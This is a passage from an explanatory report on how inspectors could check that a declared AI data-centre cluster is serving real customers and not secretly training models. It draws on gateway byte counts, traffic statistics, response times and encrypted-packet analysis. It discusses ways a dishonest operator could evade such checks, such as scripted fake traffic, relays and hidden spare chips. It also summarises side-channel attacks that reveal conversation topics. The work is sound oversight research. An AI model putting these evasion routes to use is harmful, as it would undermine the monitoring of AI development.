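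Some tokens never leave the site. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and a service may send the customer only the answer or a short summary. SemiAnalysis reports that a May 2025 update to R1 used an average of about 23,000 tokens per question on a mathematics competition, up from about 12,000 in the previous version. If a service sent only a 300-token answer, about 1% of the tokens would leave the site. Honest operators may have good commercial reasons to keep the reasoning private, but a dishonest one could claim that its chips were busy with reasoning that nobody outside could see.

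An inspector needs several more facts to turn bytes into tokens. The most useful is the format in which data crosses the gateway. The inspector could buy an account and compare the size of replies with the number of tokens billed, but this would reveal the format that customers receive, and the operator's front-end servers may repackage the data on the way. Decrypting a sample of messages at the gateway itself would be better. The inspector also needs to know how much of the traffic is text and how many reasoning tokens never cross the gateway. If the sample showed 190 to 210 bytes per token and no hidden reasoning, the uncertainty would fall from a factor of 50 to about 5% either way.

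To convert a token count into a number of chips, the inspector needs to know the model, the type of chip, the length of the requests, the share of input that comes from the cache and how fast customers get their answers. A test run could measure the combined effect of these factors. The operator would run the declared model on some of the site's chips, using recorded requests, while the inspector counted the tokens. But the operator would have a reason to slow the test down, since slower chips would make the service appear to need more chips. Running the same test on similar chips elsewhere would help to expose this, if the operator shared the model and its serving software.

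If these measures reduced the uncertainty to 5% for the tokens and 8% for the rate per chip, and the two errors were unrelated, the combined uncertainty would be about 9%. That would be a very good result for a quantity that can vary by a factor of 60 on one type of machine.

### Could a very large service go unnoticed?

Public information can also be used to test a claim about volume, because people should notice a large enough service. On the day covered by DeepSeek's figures, its chips generated an average of 1,072 output tokens per second each, including the chips that did prefill. At about 1,000 tokens per second per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would generate 100 million tokens per second, or about 260 trillion in a 30-day month. Newer chips could generate many more.

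Google regularly publishes token totals for its own models. Its API processed about 16 billion tokens a minute in the spring of 2026, about 22 billion by July (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*), and nearly 32 billion by late October (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Across all its products, Google processed over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May (PC Gamer, *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*). China as a whole used more than 500 trillion tokens a day in June (TechNode, 2026, *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows*).

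| Published total | Tokens per month | The cluster's output as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Google's API, October 2026 | 1.4 quadrillion | 19% |
| All Google products, May 2026 | 3.2 quadrillion | 8% |
| China, June 2026 | 15 quadrillion | 2% |

These shares are probably too low, because companies that report tokens "processed" presumably count input as well as output. DeepSeek's models processed 3.6 input tokens for every output token. At that ratio, the cluster would process about 1.2 quadrillion tokens a month, nearly as many as Google's entire API.

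A chatbot that kept a 100,000-chip cluster busy would give 29 billion answers a day if its average answer were 300 tokens long. Google's Gemini app has just over a billion monthly users, and each would have to ask 29 questions a day to produce that much traffic. If an operator claimed that such a cluster served the general public but few people had heard of the service, the inspector would have good reason to disbelieve the claim.

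A service for businesses could be much less visible. Programs that write code or carry out long tasks use far more tokens than a person in a chat, and a few companies can account for a large share of demand. According to Pichai, nearly 500 Google Cloud customers each processed more than 1 trillion tokens in the year to July. The hypothetical cluster would need about 14,000 customers at the 1-trillion level, or far fewer enormous ones. The public might never hear of a service with 20 enormous customers, but those customers could confirm that they used it.

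The industry totals would not reveal whether such a service was missing. China used about 500 trillion tokens a day in June, nearly four times as many as in December, according to 金融界's *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026), which cites a report from a state research institute and its partners. That is growth of roughly 25% a month. The cluster's output of 8.6 trillion tokens a day would equal about two days of that growth, which is too small to notice in a total rounded to 500 trillion. In August, Xinhua was still giving China's daily use as more than 140 trillion. The difference between the two totals may be due to an older count or a different definition, but it is 40 times as large as the cluster's output.

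The totals are also a poor guide to how much people use a service. When Google announced 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month in 2025, The Decoder argued that the number mostly reflected computing effort and that token consumption was growing faster than use. A model that reasons longer uses more tokens to answer the same question, so an operator could report rapid growth in tokens without gaining any customers.

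### What a 10% error can hide

Suppose an inspector has access to the gateway, a reliable test run and an honest chip count, and can estimate how many chips the traffic needs to within 10%. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, the inspector's best estimate might be that customers need all of them when they are using only 90,000. The other 10,000 could be training a model, and the result would still count as a match.

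Ten thousand GB200 chips are enough to train a model the size of today's largest. Lucid Computing used an AI model to estimate that training a model ten times that size would take about 69 million chip-hours, or more than nine months on 10,000 chips. Training the smaller model on the same amount of text would take a tenth of the computation, or about 29 days. This assumes that the hidden chips can exchange data freely inside the cluster.

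Random errors, such as an unusually busy day, tend to average out over a month of measurement, but a wrong figure for the rate per chip causes the same error every day. The rate may also change after the inspector has measured it. If the operator's engineers made the serving software 11% faster and did not disclose it, almost 10,000 of the 100,000 chips would become free for other work, while customers received the same number of tokens at the same speed. An agreement would therefore have to provide for repeated test runs, including one after every major change to the model or the software.

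To limit hidden capacity on such a cluster to 1,000 chips, the inspector would need an estimate accurate to 1%. The test is much more useful on small clusters, where the same percentage error represents fewer chips. On the 1,814 chips that served DeepSeek's users, a 10% error would hide only 181. An operator with 50 such clusters could still hide about 9,000 chips. But to train one large model on them, it would have to send gradients or similar data between sites, and that traffic would pass through the gateways.

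## How requests arrive from real users

An inspector who only counts tokens cannot tell a customer's question from one sent by the operator's own script. The timing and size of the requests might help distinguish them. If the operator helps decrypt the traffic at the gateway, the inspector can record when each request arrived, how many tokens the question and answer contained, and which account sent it. The text can stay private. Cloud companies have analysed billions of such records from their own services, so an inspector can compare a claimed service with real ones.

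### What an inspector can measure

The simplest measurement is the request rate at different hours and on different days. For example, a service might receive 40 requests per second at 3 p.m. and 8 at 4 a.m., which is 20% of the afternoon rate. The carrier could roughly estimate the request rate from the volume of encrypted data, but the other measurements need more access.

Burstiness describes how unevenly requests arrive within a short period. The usual measure is the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of the gaps between requests divided by their mean. If five requests arrive two seconds apart, all four gaps are the same and the CV is 0. If the first four arrive together and the fifth comes eight seconds later, the mean gap is still two seconds, but the standard deviation is about 3.5 seconds and the CV is 1.7. Many people acting independently at a steady overall rate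 produce a CV of about 1. A much higher value suggests that something is bunching the requests, such as a program that submits jobs in batches.

The inspector needs the whole distribution of input and output lengths, because a few huge requests can distort an average. For example, five inputs of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 10,000 tokens have a mean of 2,052 and a median of 70.

Client concentration is the share of requests that comes from the largest clients, where a client is one account or application. If ten clients send a total of 1,000 requests and one of them sends 910, the top 10% of clients account for 91% of the traffic. One client can be an app with a million users, so a service with few clients can still serve many people.

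The last measurement is the gap between turns of a conversation. If a customer asks a question at 10:00:00 and a follow-up at 10:01:40, the gap is 100 seconds, which includes the model's time to answer and the customer's time to read and type. An inspector may have to work out which requests belong to the same conversation. In *SMetric*, a study of requests to Alibaba's models, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain that the requests carry no conversation label and that intermediary servers can hide who sent them. They reconstructed the conversations afterwards. An inspector could try the same, since each new request normally repeats the conversation so far.

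### Alibaba's 3.54 billion requests

*ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.54 billion requests sent to 12 models over four months. The requests came from Alibaba's cloud service, which runs on the order of 10,000 chips in dozens of regions and supports applications from hundreds of companies. The models included general-purpose ones of several sizes and specialised ones for role-playing, completing code and interpreting images.

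Request rates peaked in the afternoon and dropped in the early morning, most sharply for code completion. Burstiness was less predictable. The largest general-purpose model had bursty traffic throughout Monday and Tuesday but steady traffic on Thursday and Friday, so an inspector who set the normal range on Monday would have raised a false alarm by the end of the week. Traffic to the role-playing model stayed non-bursty throughout the day the researchers examined. Xiang and colleagues think this is because people mostly reach that model through chatbots, while companies' software sends batches of requests to the general-purpose models. They also fitted standard statistical distributions to the gaps between requests, and a different distribution fitted best for each of three models.

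Input lengths had a long tail, with some requests far longer than the rest. Output lengths mostly followed an exponential distribution, so an answer already 500 tokens long has, on average, as many tokens still to come as one that has just begun. Average input and output lengths shifted independently during the day, by factors of up to 1.63 and 1.46 respectively. Between midnight and the afternoon, the average input to the mid-sized general model grew by 13% while its average output shrank by 18%. Longer inputs had only a weak tendency to get longer outputs.

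A few clients caused much of this movement. For the smallest general-purpose model, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests. Each top client's burstiness and request lengths stayed fairly consistent, and it was mainly the client's request rate that changed. One of them, Client A, sent short requests in bursts. When its rate peaked on Tuesday night, the model's total traffic became bursty too, and when its rate climbed in the early morning, the average input became shorter. The same effect appeared in one of the image models. Nine hours into the day, a client whose images were all about 1,200 tokens increased its rate, and the total number of image tokens jumped while the volume of text stayed level.

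Traffic to DeepSeek's R1, which Alibaba also hosts, was quite different. It came from 25,913 clients, and the top ten sent only half of the requests. The rate still rose and fell with the time of day, but the CV stayed close to 1 or below it. In a 12-hour sample of almost 2 million requests, the researchers identified about 10% as part of multi-turn conversations. These averaged 3.5 turns, and the gaps between turns clustered around 100 seconds, though some were much longer. The method missed conversations that began or ended outside the 12 hours, so the true share may be higher.

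Alibaba's platform carried real traffic of both kinds at the same time, with bursts from a few dominant clients and steady requests from thousands of smaller ones.

### A marketplace without a quiet time

Even the daily cycle can disappear. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.48 billion requests sent over four months to more than 50 models through a marketplace that sells computing time on over 4,000 machines around the world. It found no pronounced daily cycle in the number of requests and attributes this to the platform's global reach, since afternoon in Shanghai is the middle of the night in New York. An inspector who expected Alibaba's afternoon peak would have flagged an honest business. But a dishonest operator could run a script at a constant rate and claim that its customers live all over the world.

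The inspector could test that excuse by separating the requests by country, if accounts or network addresses show where users are. Requests from each country should then follow its own day and night. *ShareChat* (2025), a study of conversations that users shared publicly, adjusted the times to users' local time. ChatGPT activity peaked at around 9 a.m. and again at 5 p.m., and activity on Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, had a similar but flatter pattern. The study attributes the similarity to people's daily routines.

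But when people use a chatbot depends on what they use it for. Students used one university's study assistant most at around 11 a.m. and least between 2 and 5 a.m., according to *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (2026). *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) reports that computer science students used their course assistants heavily from 6 p.m. to 1 a.m. In 2025, ChatGPT and Claude did better on weekdays, while Grok, Perplexity and DeepSeek did better on weekends, according to a report from the internet company Cloudflare quoted in CIOL's *ChatGPT leads GenAI usage as Claude, Perplexity and Gemini climb*. An inspector therefore needs to know who a service's customers are supposed to be before predicting when their requests will arrive.

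The marketplace's volume had no clear daily cycle, but its short-term variation did. Zhang and colleagues counted the requests in each second, then calculated the CV of the counts and the average squared change from one second to the next for every five minutes. Unlike the CV, the second measure depends on the order of the counts. For example, the counts 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8 and the counts 2, 8, 2, 8, 2, 8 have the same CV, but their average squared changes are 7.2 and 36. On the marketplace, the second-to-second changes were smallest around midday and largest late at night. An inspector might find a daily rhythm of human use in these changes that the hourly totals do not show. The CV in this study is not comparable with Alibaba's, which describes the gaps between requests rather than the counts per second.

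The marketplace's patterns also depended on the model. Requests to models with fewer than 10 billion weights varied sharply from second to second but were fairly even over five minutes, while requests to the large models that are divided into experts came in bigger, slower waves. These differences persisted throughout the week. Xiang and colleagues found only a weak link between input and output lengths, but Zhang and colleagues found a strong one that changed direction as inputs grew. With the small models, the median answer grew until the input reached about 1,500 to 2,000 tokens, then shrank by more than 60% for very long inputs, perhaps because people often submit long documents to get a short summary.

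Both teams released software that generates similar traffic for testing servers, and an operator could obtain it as easily as an inspector could.

### Customers that are programs

More and more requests come from agents, programs that use a model to carry out a task in many steps, such as writing code and testing it. In *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied 11.7 million requests over two weeks on an agent platform that runs on more than 10,000 chips. The researchers, several of whom work at the Chinese technology company Ant Group, separated tasks started by people from tasks started by software. People's tasks followed the working day, while the automated ones, 35.8% of the total, were spread more evenly around the clock. Many automated tasks repeated, and 88.3% of the recurring tasks belonged to groups that typically ran again within 30 minutes.

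Across the whole platform, weekday requests still fell at night to 17.6% of the daytime level, partly because people's tasks included the largest ones. The chips' power use fell only to 80% of its daytime level, so even at an honest site, chips can keep drawing most of their daytime power when the gateway receives few requests.

A working agent sends its next request as soon as it has the model's last answer and the results of any tools it used. On this platform, the median time between requests was 8.3 seconds in these automatic loops and 17 seconds when a person wrote the next request. The median request contained about 70,000 tokens of input and only 188 of output, so an inspector who watched only the output would miss most of the text passing through the gateway.

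Coding agents also send repeated requests in quick succession. Wang and colleagues recorded two hours of traffic on two Alibaba clusters that serve only these agents. The agents sent most of the requests themselves, often within seconds of the previous answer, and the largest quarter of sessions used over 80% of the tokens. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,300 sessions from their own daily work with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. These sessions contained about 350,000 model calls, or roughly 80 per session, compared with 3.5 turns per R1 conversation at Alibaba.

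People still leave some trace in this traffic. Zhu and colleagues found human-paced pauses between the long automatic stretches. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found that sessions spent far more time idle than working in day-long records from three agent applications, and it mentions users who stop to think or to approve a step. Agents that run on a schedule don't have to wait for a person.

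An operator could therefore explain almost any mechanical pattern by saying that the customers are agents. The inspector should ask in advance how much of the traffic comes from agents and which accounts send it. If the operator says 30%, the other 70% should still show daily cycles and human-length pauses. If the operator says all of it comes from scheduled agents, the inspector can test very little using timing.

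### Do the clients add up to the total?

Real services differ so much that comparing one with an average service is a weak test. The inspector can learn more by checking whether the parts of a single service are consistent with each other. In the Alibaba study, changes in a few clients' request rates explained much of the change in the total rate, so the inspector could check whether changes in a service's total match changes in its individual clients' rates.

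A hypothetical service has two clients. An office app sends 2,000-token inputs, mostly during the day, and an automated program sends 500-token inputs at a constant rate.

| | Office app, requests per second | Program, requests per second | Total, requests per second | Average input, tokens | Ingress as plain text, bytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon | 60 | 20 | 80 | 1,625 | 520,000 |
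| Night | 10 | 20 | 30 | 1,000 | 120,000 |

Neither client changes the length of its requests, but the average input falls at night because the program, which sends shorter requests, accounts for a larger share of the traffic. Ingress should fall to 23% of its afternoon level, while the number of requests falls only to 38%. If the carrier's counters showed ingress also falling only to 38%, the inspector would have reason to ask about the mismatch.

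The total has to come from the carrier's counters, because the operator's client records would match a total from its own log in any case. Records from the clients themselves would also help if the clients are real and independent.

This check can expose an edited log, but it won't expose fake requests that the operator actually sent, because those produce real bytes. Fake clients may, however, be too similar to one another. If an operator designed a convincing daily curve for the whole service and divided it among 2,000 accounts, each account would have a small copy of the same curve. At Alibaba, clients differed widely in burstiness and request length.

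*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) describes huge spikes in the numbers of users and conversations after September 2024 in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The share of conversations that came from returning users fell sharply, which would be unexpected if the chatbot were simply becoming more popular. Many of the new conversations followed a template, as though programs had sent them. Removing these cut the spikes by more than half, but the numbers were still abnormally high, and the researchers excluded everything after that date from their main analysis. Programs may have sent those requests for ordinary reasons, so an inspector who found the same pattern at a declared cluster would have reason to question the operator but would not have proof of fake customers.

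### Events that the operator does not control

Real customers also react to events outside the service. When a rival's chatbot stops working, some of its users will try another one. The operator of the inspected cluster does not choose when this happens and cannot be sure how many people will come, so this reaction is harder to fake convincingly than a daily traffic curve.

ChatGPT had a worldwide outage on 10 June 2025. Digital Journal reported a projection by QR Code Generator, based on Google search data, that searches for DeepSeek would reach 2.13 million that day, 109% above the average for the previous 30 days. Searches for Claude were projected to rise 95%. Digital Watch's *Deepseek searches soar after ChatGPT outage* (2025) gave the same percentages as increases that had already happened. These figures make it plausible that requests rise during a rival's outage, but an inspector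 could not use them to predict by how much, because they are projections of searches rather than measurements of requests.

Some users probably wait out an outage instead of switching to another AI service. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) compiled a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers and compared the dates with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain where people run automated trading programs. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of addresses releasing new trading programs fell to 67% of the usual level, and it recovered on the third day after the outage. Programs that were already running carried on as usual. If every developer had switched smoothly to another AI service, new releases should not have fallen like this. The blockchain does not record which AI service a developer uses, so Wu could not measure how many switched.

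The rival's outage may also affect the inspected service. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, notes that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three to be down at once. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), Grok's owner, SpaceXAI, blamed a failure at its Memphis computing center and apologized to partners who also use the site. Public information did not establish whether the outages had a common cause. An inspector who expected Claude's traffic to rise because ChatGPT was down would have recorded a false mismatch that morning. The test's rules should exclude such cases before anyone looks at the results.

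The effect of a single outage may be too small to notice. Suppose that a service's traffic at a given hour normally varies by 10% from week to week (one standard deviation), and that a rival's outage adds 8%. That increase would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. If the inspector averages over 25 outages with independent errors, the standard deviation falls to 2%, and an 8% increase becomes four standard deviations. Wu's registry has 709 outages that lasted between one hour and a day at 17 companies that develop AI models, which is more than one outage a day. Because outages are so frequent, the inspector would have to choose comparison hours carefully, so that no major rival was down during them.

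This test is meant to detect fake customers. It can't detect partial cover, because real customers will respond to a rival's outage whatever the rest of the cluster is doing.

Holidays are easier for an inspector to plan for, but also easier for an operator to fake, because everyone knows the dates. Students' use of the course assistants fell noticeably during the autumn break, recovered afterwards and typically peaked before exams. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) reports a more extreme case, a teaching chatbot that received 59.7% of a semester's use in one exam week, but it found no significant spikes in students' use of an unrestricted AI assistant. A public holiday in one country should mainly affect customers in that country, and business customers more than people chatting at home, so an operator who lowered all the fake traffic equally that day would not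 reproduce the real pattern.

New models have a less predictable effect. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) examined three model releases in early 2025 using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can choose among hundreds of models. Customers adopted all three new models quickly, and demand settled within a few weeks. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, clearly fell, but use of other companies' comparison models did not visibly change. After Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, none of the comparison models lost traffic at the time. Popular apps also used several models at once, so adding a new one did not require dropping an old one.

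It is not a mismatch if the inspected service keeps its customers after a rival releases a better model. A drop in traffic is more likely when the cluster serves an older model and the same developer releases a successor, but even then the old model's traffic should not disappear immediately. Using data from late 2025, Li, He and colleagues found in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) that customers were still using older versions of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models after newer ones had come out. They suggest that companies may keep a version they have already tested with their own software, though they did not follow individual customers to see when they switched.

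## Response times and what encrypted traffic reveals

Users notice slow replies, so a chat service has to start answering within a second or two even at its busiest hour. An inspector can time the replies from an ordinary account, and a network carrier can record the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets that contain them, both without relying on the operator's logs.

### How quickly a service has to answer

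Time to first token is the time from when a customer sends a request until the first token of the answer arrives. *FairBatching* (2025) divides it into the time the request waits in a queue and the time the chips spend on prefill. A customer's measurement also includes network delay. Time between tokens is the gap between one token of the answer and the next. If a 300-token answer starts after 1.2 seconds and the other 299 tokens follow 20 milliseconds apart, the full answer takes about 7.2 seconds to arrive.

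MLCommons (2026), the industry group behind the MLPerf hardware benchmarks, requires 99% of requests in its server test with DeepSeek's R1 to get their first token within two seconds, and allows up to 80 milliseconds for each later token. A stricter interactive test allows 1.5 seconds and 15 milliseconds. Even at 80 milliseconds per token, a service produces 12.5 tokens per second, about twice the typical reading speed given in *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025).

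Load lengthens both the wait for the first token and the gaps between tokens. If a cluster can start 100 requests per second and 120 arrive every second for ten seconds, 200 are left waiting. The next customer waits two seconds before the chips start on their request. Larger batches widen the gaps between tokens, as they did in the Vera Rubin results.

*Tropical* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the cluster's design determines whether heavy load delays the first token or the later ones more. If the same chips do prefill and decode, reading a new request interrupts the answers in progress and the gaps between tokens grow. If separate chips do the two jobs, tokens arrive more steadily, but new requests queue for the prefill chips. Short requests waited in that queue for nearly ten times as long as the prefill itself took. DeepSeek separates the two jobs, so an inspector should expect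 heavy load there to delay the first token more than the later ones.

An operator needs spare chips to keep the queue short during busy periods. Batch work, such as summarizing a million documents by morning, can wait, and chips get through more work without time limits. Nvidia reports that 288 of its GB300 chips produced 2,494,310 tokens per second with R1 when requests could wait, but 1,555,110 under the server limits. An operator whose customers need quick answers can therefore justify about 60% more chips for the same number of tokens.

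Quick replies at the afternoon peak show that the cluster has enough chips for its customers at that hour, but not how many are left over. If the operator took too many chips for training in the afternoon, replies would slow down, but at night it could take a large share without customers noticing.

### What encryption leaves visible

Encryption hides the text from a carrier, but not the size, timing and direction of each packet or the number of connections. It adds only a small, fixed number of bytes, so a longer message still makes a longer packet. Packet sizes reveal a lot about AI services because many send their answers one or a few tokens at a time.

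*NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an 804-byte packet from DeepSeek's API. The labels around the text took up 264 bytes per token, so the packet held three tokens with 12 characters between them (3 × 264 + 12 = 804). With a format this regular, an inspector could count tokens without reading any text. The labels also exceeded the 200 bytes per token that Cankaya and colleagues treated as an upper bound on packaging.

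McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether such packets reveal the subject of a conversation. They took 100 ways of asking whether money laundering is legal, sent each one 100 times to 28 models from major providers, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora. They trained classifiers on the packet sizes and timings, then tested them on phrasings that the classifiers had not seen. The score they used rewards a classifier for finding the money-laundering conversations without flagging others. Guessing would score about 50%, and a perfect classifier 100%. The best classifier scored at least 98% on 13 of the models and 71% on the most resistant one, from Amazon. (The paper's text says that 17 models exceeded 98%, but its detailed results do not support this.)

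McDonald and Bar Or also projected that if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering, an eavesdropper could find 20% of those conversations with no false alarms for 17 models. This projection is fragile because a single false alarm in their test would have cut the projected share of correct flags from 100% to below 5%. That estimate assumes the test included about 2,300 unrelated conversations, which fits the published percentages.

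Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, tried to identify the model rather than the subject of the conversation. They recorded 60,000 conversations with ten small open models on their own server. A classifier identified the right model 97.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The most useful clue was the pattern of bursts in which the data arrived. With 20 candidate models, accuracy was 92.2%. In a separate test, rewording the requests cut accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%.

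An inspector could record traffic from the declared model running on similar hardware and check whether the service's traffic looks the same. However, Pouryousef and colleagues think the traffic pattern reflects the whole serving system, so a legitimate software update might look like a change of model. Their classifier also had to choose from the models it was trained on, which would not include an operator's unreleased model.

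Agents leave a coarser pattern. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, found that an agent making a picture sends a short text, pauses, then delivers a large burst of data, while an ordinary text conversation flows fairly evenly. Their classifier recognised five kinds of agent behaviour with 94.1% accuracy and told 50 agents apart with 86.7% accuracy. If an operator says its customers use agents to make pictures or run code, those customers' connections should show these pauses and bursts.

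Outsiders can therefore recognise a model's streamed replies, at least when they can separate one conversation from another. That is easy on the user's side of the service, where all four teams recorded traffic. None of them tested the mixed stream of conversations that an operator's front-end servers may send through a cluster's gateway.

### The privacy cost

The same signals reveal what users ask about. Zhang, Wu and colleagues reconstructed conversations from medical and legal applications, recovering on average about 70% of the information in each conversation. Zhang, Deng and colleagues inferred people's occupations from the agents they used. For 49 volunteers, their top three guesses from 12 occupational groups included the right one 69.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guesses. Microsoft (2025) warns that a government or an internet provider could identify people who ask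 about protests, banned material or elections.

An inspector who stored the size and time of every packet would have the data needed for this kind of surveillance. Under an international agreement, the inspector might work for a rival government. Users' governments would have good reason to object, even if the inspector promised never to decrypt anything.

The volume test needs much less detail, only bytes per minute for the whole site. Pouryousef and colleagues identified the model only 23% of the time from a reply's total size, compared with 87% from the sizes of its bursts. A total for thousands of customers should reveal even less about any one of them. Inspectors could limit packet-by-packet recordings to their own test accounts, which would expose nobody else's conversations.

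### Padding and batching

Several providers have made their traffic harder to read since McDonald and Bar Or warned them in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral add random text of varying length to the streamed messages, as Cloudflare began doing in 2024. OpenAI's padding is on by default, but customers can switch it off to save bandwidth, according to its software documentation page *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*. Some other providers declined to make changes or never responded.

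Google, Anthropic and Alibaba were already sending tokens in batches, probably for efficiency. The average batch ranged from about 4 tokens at Alibaba to 55 for one of Google's models.

These measures reduce the leak but do not eliminate it. On a version of GPT-4o mini that Microsoft hosts, padding lowered the Whisper Leak score from 97.5% to 92.9%, which Microsoft considers low enough to remove the practical risk. But an application may buy padded answers from a provider and then send them to its own users one token at a time, without the padding. Zhang, Wu and colleagues examined seven common arrangements and found full protection only in the largest companies' own chatbots.

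Padding stops an inspector from working out the number of tokens in a single packet from its size, because 804 bytes no longer means three tokens. The volume test can still work, since random padding averages out over millions of messages and a decrypted sample would show the average. Batching hides the gaps between tokens, but an outsider who knows the batch size can still work out the average speed. For example, a service that writes a token every 20 milliseconds and sends 18 at a time produces one message every 0.36 seconds.

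Dummy packets would distort the test more. McDonald and Bar Or tried them as another protection and found that they typically double or triple the traffic. An operator could adopt them for good privacy reasons, and an inspector who could not decrypt the traffic would then overestimate the number of tokens, and of chips needed to generate them, by a factor of two or three.

### Buying the service

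In a test purchase, inspectors open ordinary accounts, send requests at varied hours and measure the replies. Martin and Dogar (2026), in *WANSpec*, took similar measurements on Amazon's cloud while studying how to spread work between data centers. They sent requests of fewer than ten tokens from seven regions to Claude 3 Haiku in six regions, taking 40 measurements every 15 minutes for three days. They ran this three-day test in August 2025 and again in January 2026, collecting over 900,000 measurements of time to first token.

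Replies in London were slower during the local daytime, as expected if people are using the service. Oregon had no such pattern, so an inspector can't treat steady reply times as evidence of fake customers. The slowest replies in London, Oregon and Virginia took so long that a request to another continent could get a faster reply. Connection times stayed stable in the second round, which suggests that the delays came from queues at the data centers and not from the network.

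The test requests should be the same length each time. Li and colleagues point out that total reply time depends on the lengths of the question and answer as well as on queuing, batching and network delay. Inspectors could also use a standard method, MLPerf Endpoints, which tests services through their APIs. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* presents it as an extension of MLCommons' existing benchmarks. According to Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks*, it shows how the time to first token changes as more people use a service at once.

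Customers can check which model a service runs as well as how fast it responds. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 unofficial services that claimed to provide access to well-known models and audited three of them. The three often behaved differently from the official services, and some showed signs of running a different model from the one they advertised. An inspector could use the same approach to check whether a declared service offers the declared model.

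Test purchases can show which model a service seems to use and, in some places, that it slows down under load. Like other checks from the public internet, they don't show which site did the work. Reply times don't reveal total volume either, because a cluster with 1,000 busy chips may reply as quickly as one with 10,000.

Inspectors could test for a connection to the declared site by sending bursts of requests at secret times and looking for them in the gateway's counters. On a cluster that writes 10 million tokens per second, 10,000 requests for 300-token answers, spread over ten seconds, would add 3% to the output. If ten-second readings normally vary by 10%, the inspectors would need about 400 readings with the extra requests and 400 without them to see the difference clearly. That would take 4 million requests, which the operator might well notice. Even a clear result would show only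 that the answers passed through the site.

### How far timing can locate a reply

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for at most 100 kilometres between the two ends. A machine that answers within 5 milliseconds is therefore at most 500 kilometres away. The operator can delay an answer but can't make it travel faster, so the response time gives a maximum distance but no minimum.

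The front-end server accepts the connection within milliseconds, but this timing locates that server, not the machine running the model. The model's answer takes much longer. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) reports a median wait of about 1.3 seconds for the first byte across 30 requests sent to a commercial model through a relay. The relay's own processing took only milliseconds. In 1.3 seconds a signal could travel to a point 130,000 kilometres away and back, so the measurement doesn't rule out any place on Earth.

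Measuring response times from several cities would help cancel out the chips' processing time. But if all requests go through one front-end server, it also cancels out the travel time from that server to the cluster, so the result locates the front-end server rather than the cluster. The gaps between tokens don't help locate the cluster either, because a longer route delays every token by about the same amount.

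The operator may also have a legitimate reason to answer from another site. Li and Du (2026) note in *HACO* that serving platforms let customers or software choose between regions, so identical requests may run in different places. According to Martin and Dogar, Amazon's documentation suggests using other regions when demand is high. The operator may route requests as it likes, but it can't count work done elsewhere towards the declared cluster's chip-hours.

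### Batch jobs, agents and relays

If an operator says its cluster runs customers' batch jobs overnight, reply times reveal almost nothing, because the chips may run at full load until morning and then send the results in one large transfer. Inspectors can submit their own job and check whether it comes back by the deadline, but this is a much weaker test than timing a conversation.

If the operator explains its traffic as batch work, the inspector can apply the faster batch rate to the volume test. At Nvidia's rates for R1, 54 million tokens per second would occupy 10,000 chips under the server limits but only about 6,200 if the requests could wait. An operator whose customers can wait also has less reason to keep chips idle for busy periods, so it shouldn't be able to claim both the flexibility of batch work and the spare capacity of a chat service for the same tokens.

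A long-running agent may work for hours before its user sees a result. If the agent's software runs on the customer's computer, every call to the model still crosses the gateway, and the delays add up. A delay of 1.3 seconds per call would add 104 seconds of waiting to an average session in Zhu and colleagues' data, which has about 80 calls. These customers therefore still care about speed, and inspectors can test it. If the software runs inside the cluster, perhaps only the task and the finished work cross the gateway. An inspector then can't tell from the reply time whether the agent was working, waiting for a tool or idle.

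A relay defeats the test purchase more thoroughly. The declared site could forward every request to a second site and return the answers while training a model on its own chips. Inspectors with test accounts would get genuine answers from the right model, and those answers would arrive more slowly when the second site was busy.

The extra traffic could expose the relay, however. For a question of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 300, sent as plain text, a site that does its own inference receives 4,000 bytes and sends 1,200. A relay forwards the question to the second site and the answer to the customer, so it both receives and sends 5,200 bytes. An inspector who counted only egress would therefore estimate more than four times as many output tokens as the customers received. Comparing egress with ingress and checking where the outgoing data went would give the inspector a good chance of finding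 the second site, unless the operator had connected the two sites by a cable that the inspector didn't know about.

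## Whether the customers exist

A test purchase shows that the service responds to the inspector, but not that anyone else wants to use it. The inspector also has to find out who is sending the requests and why.

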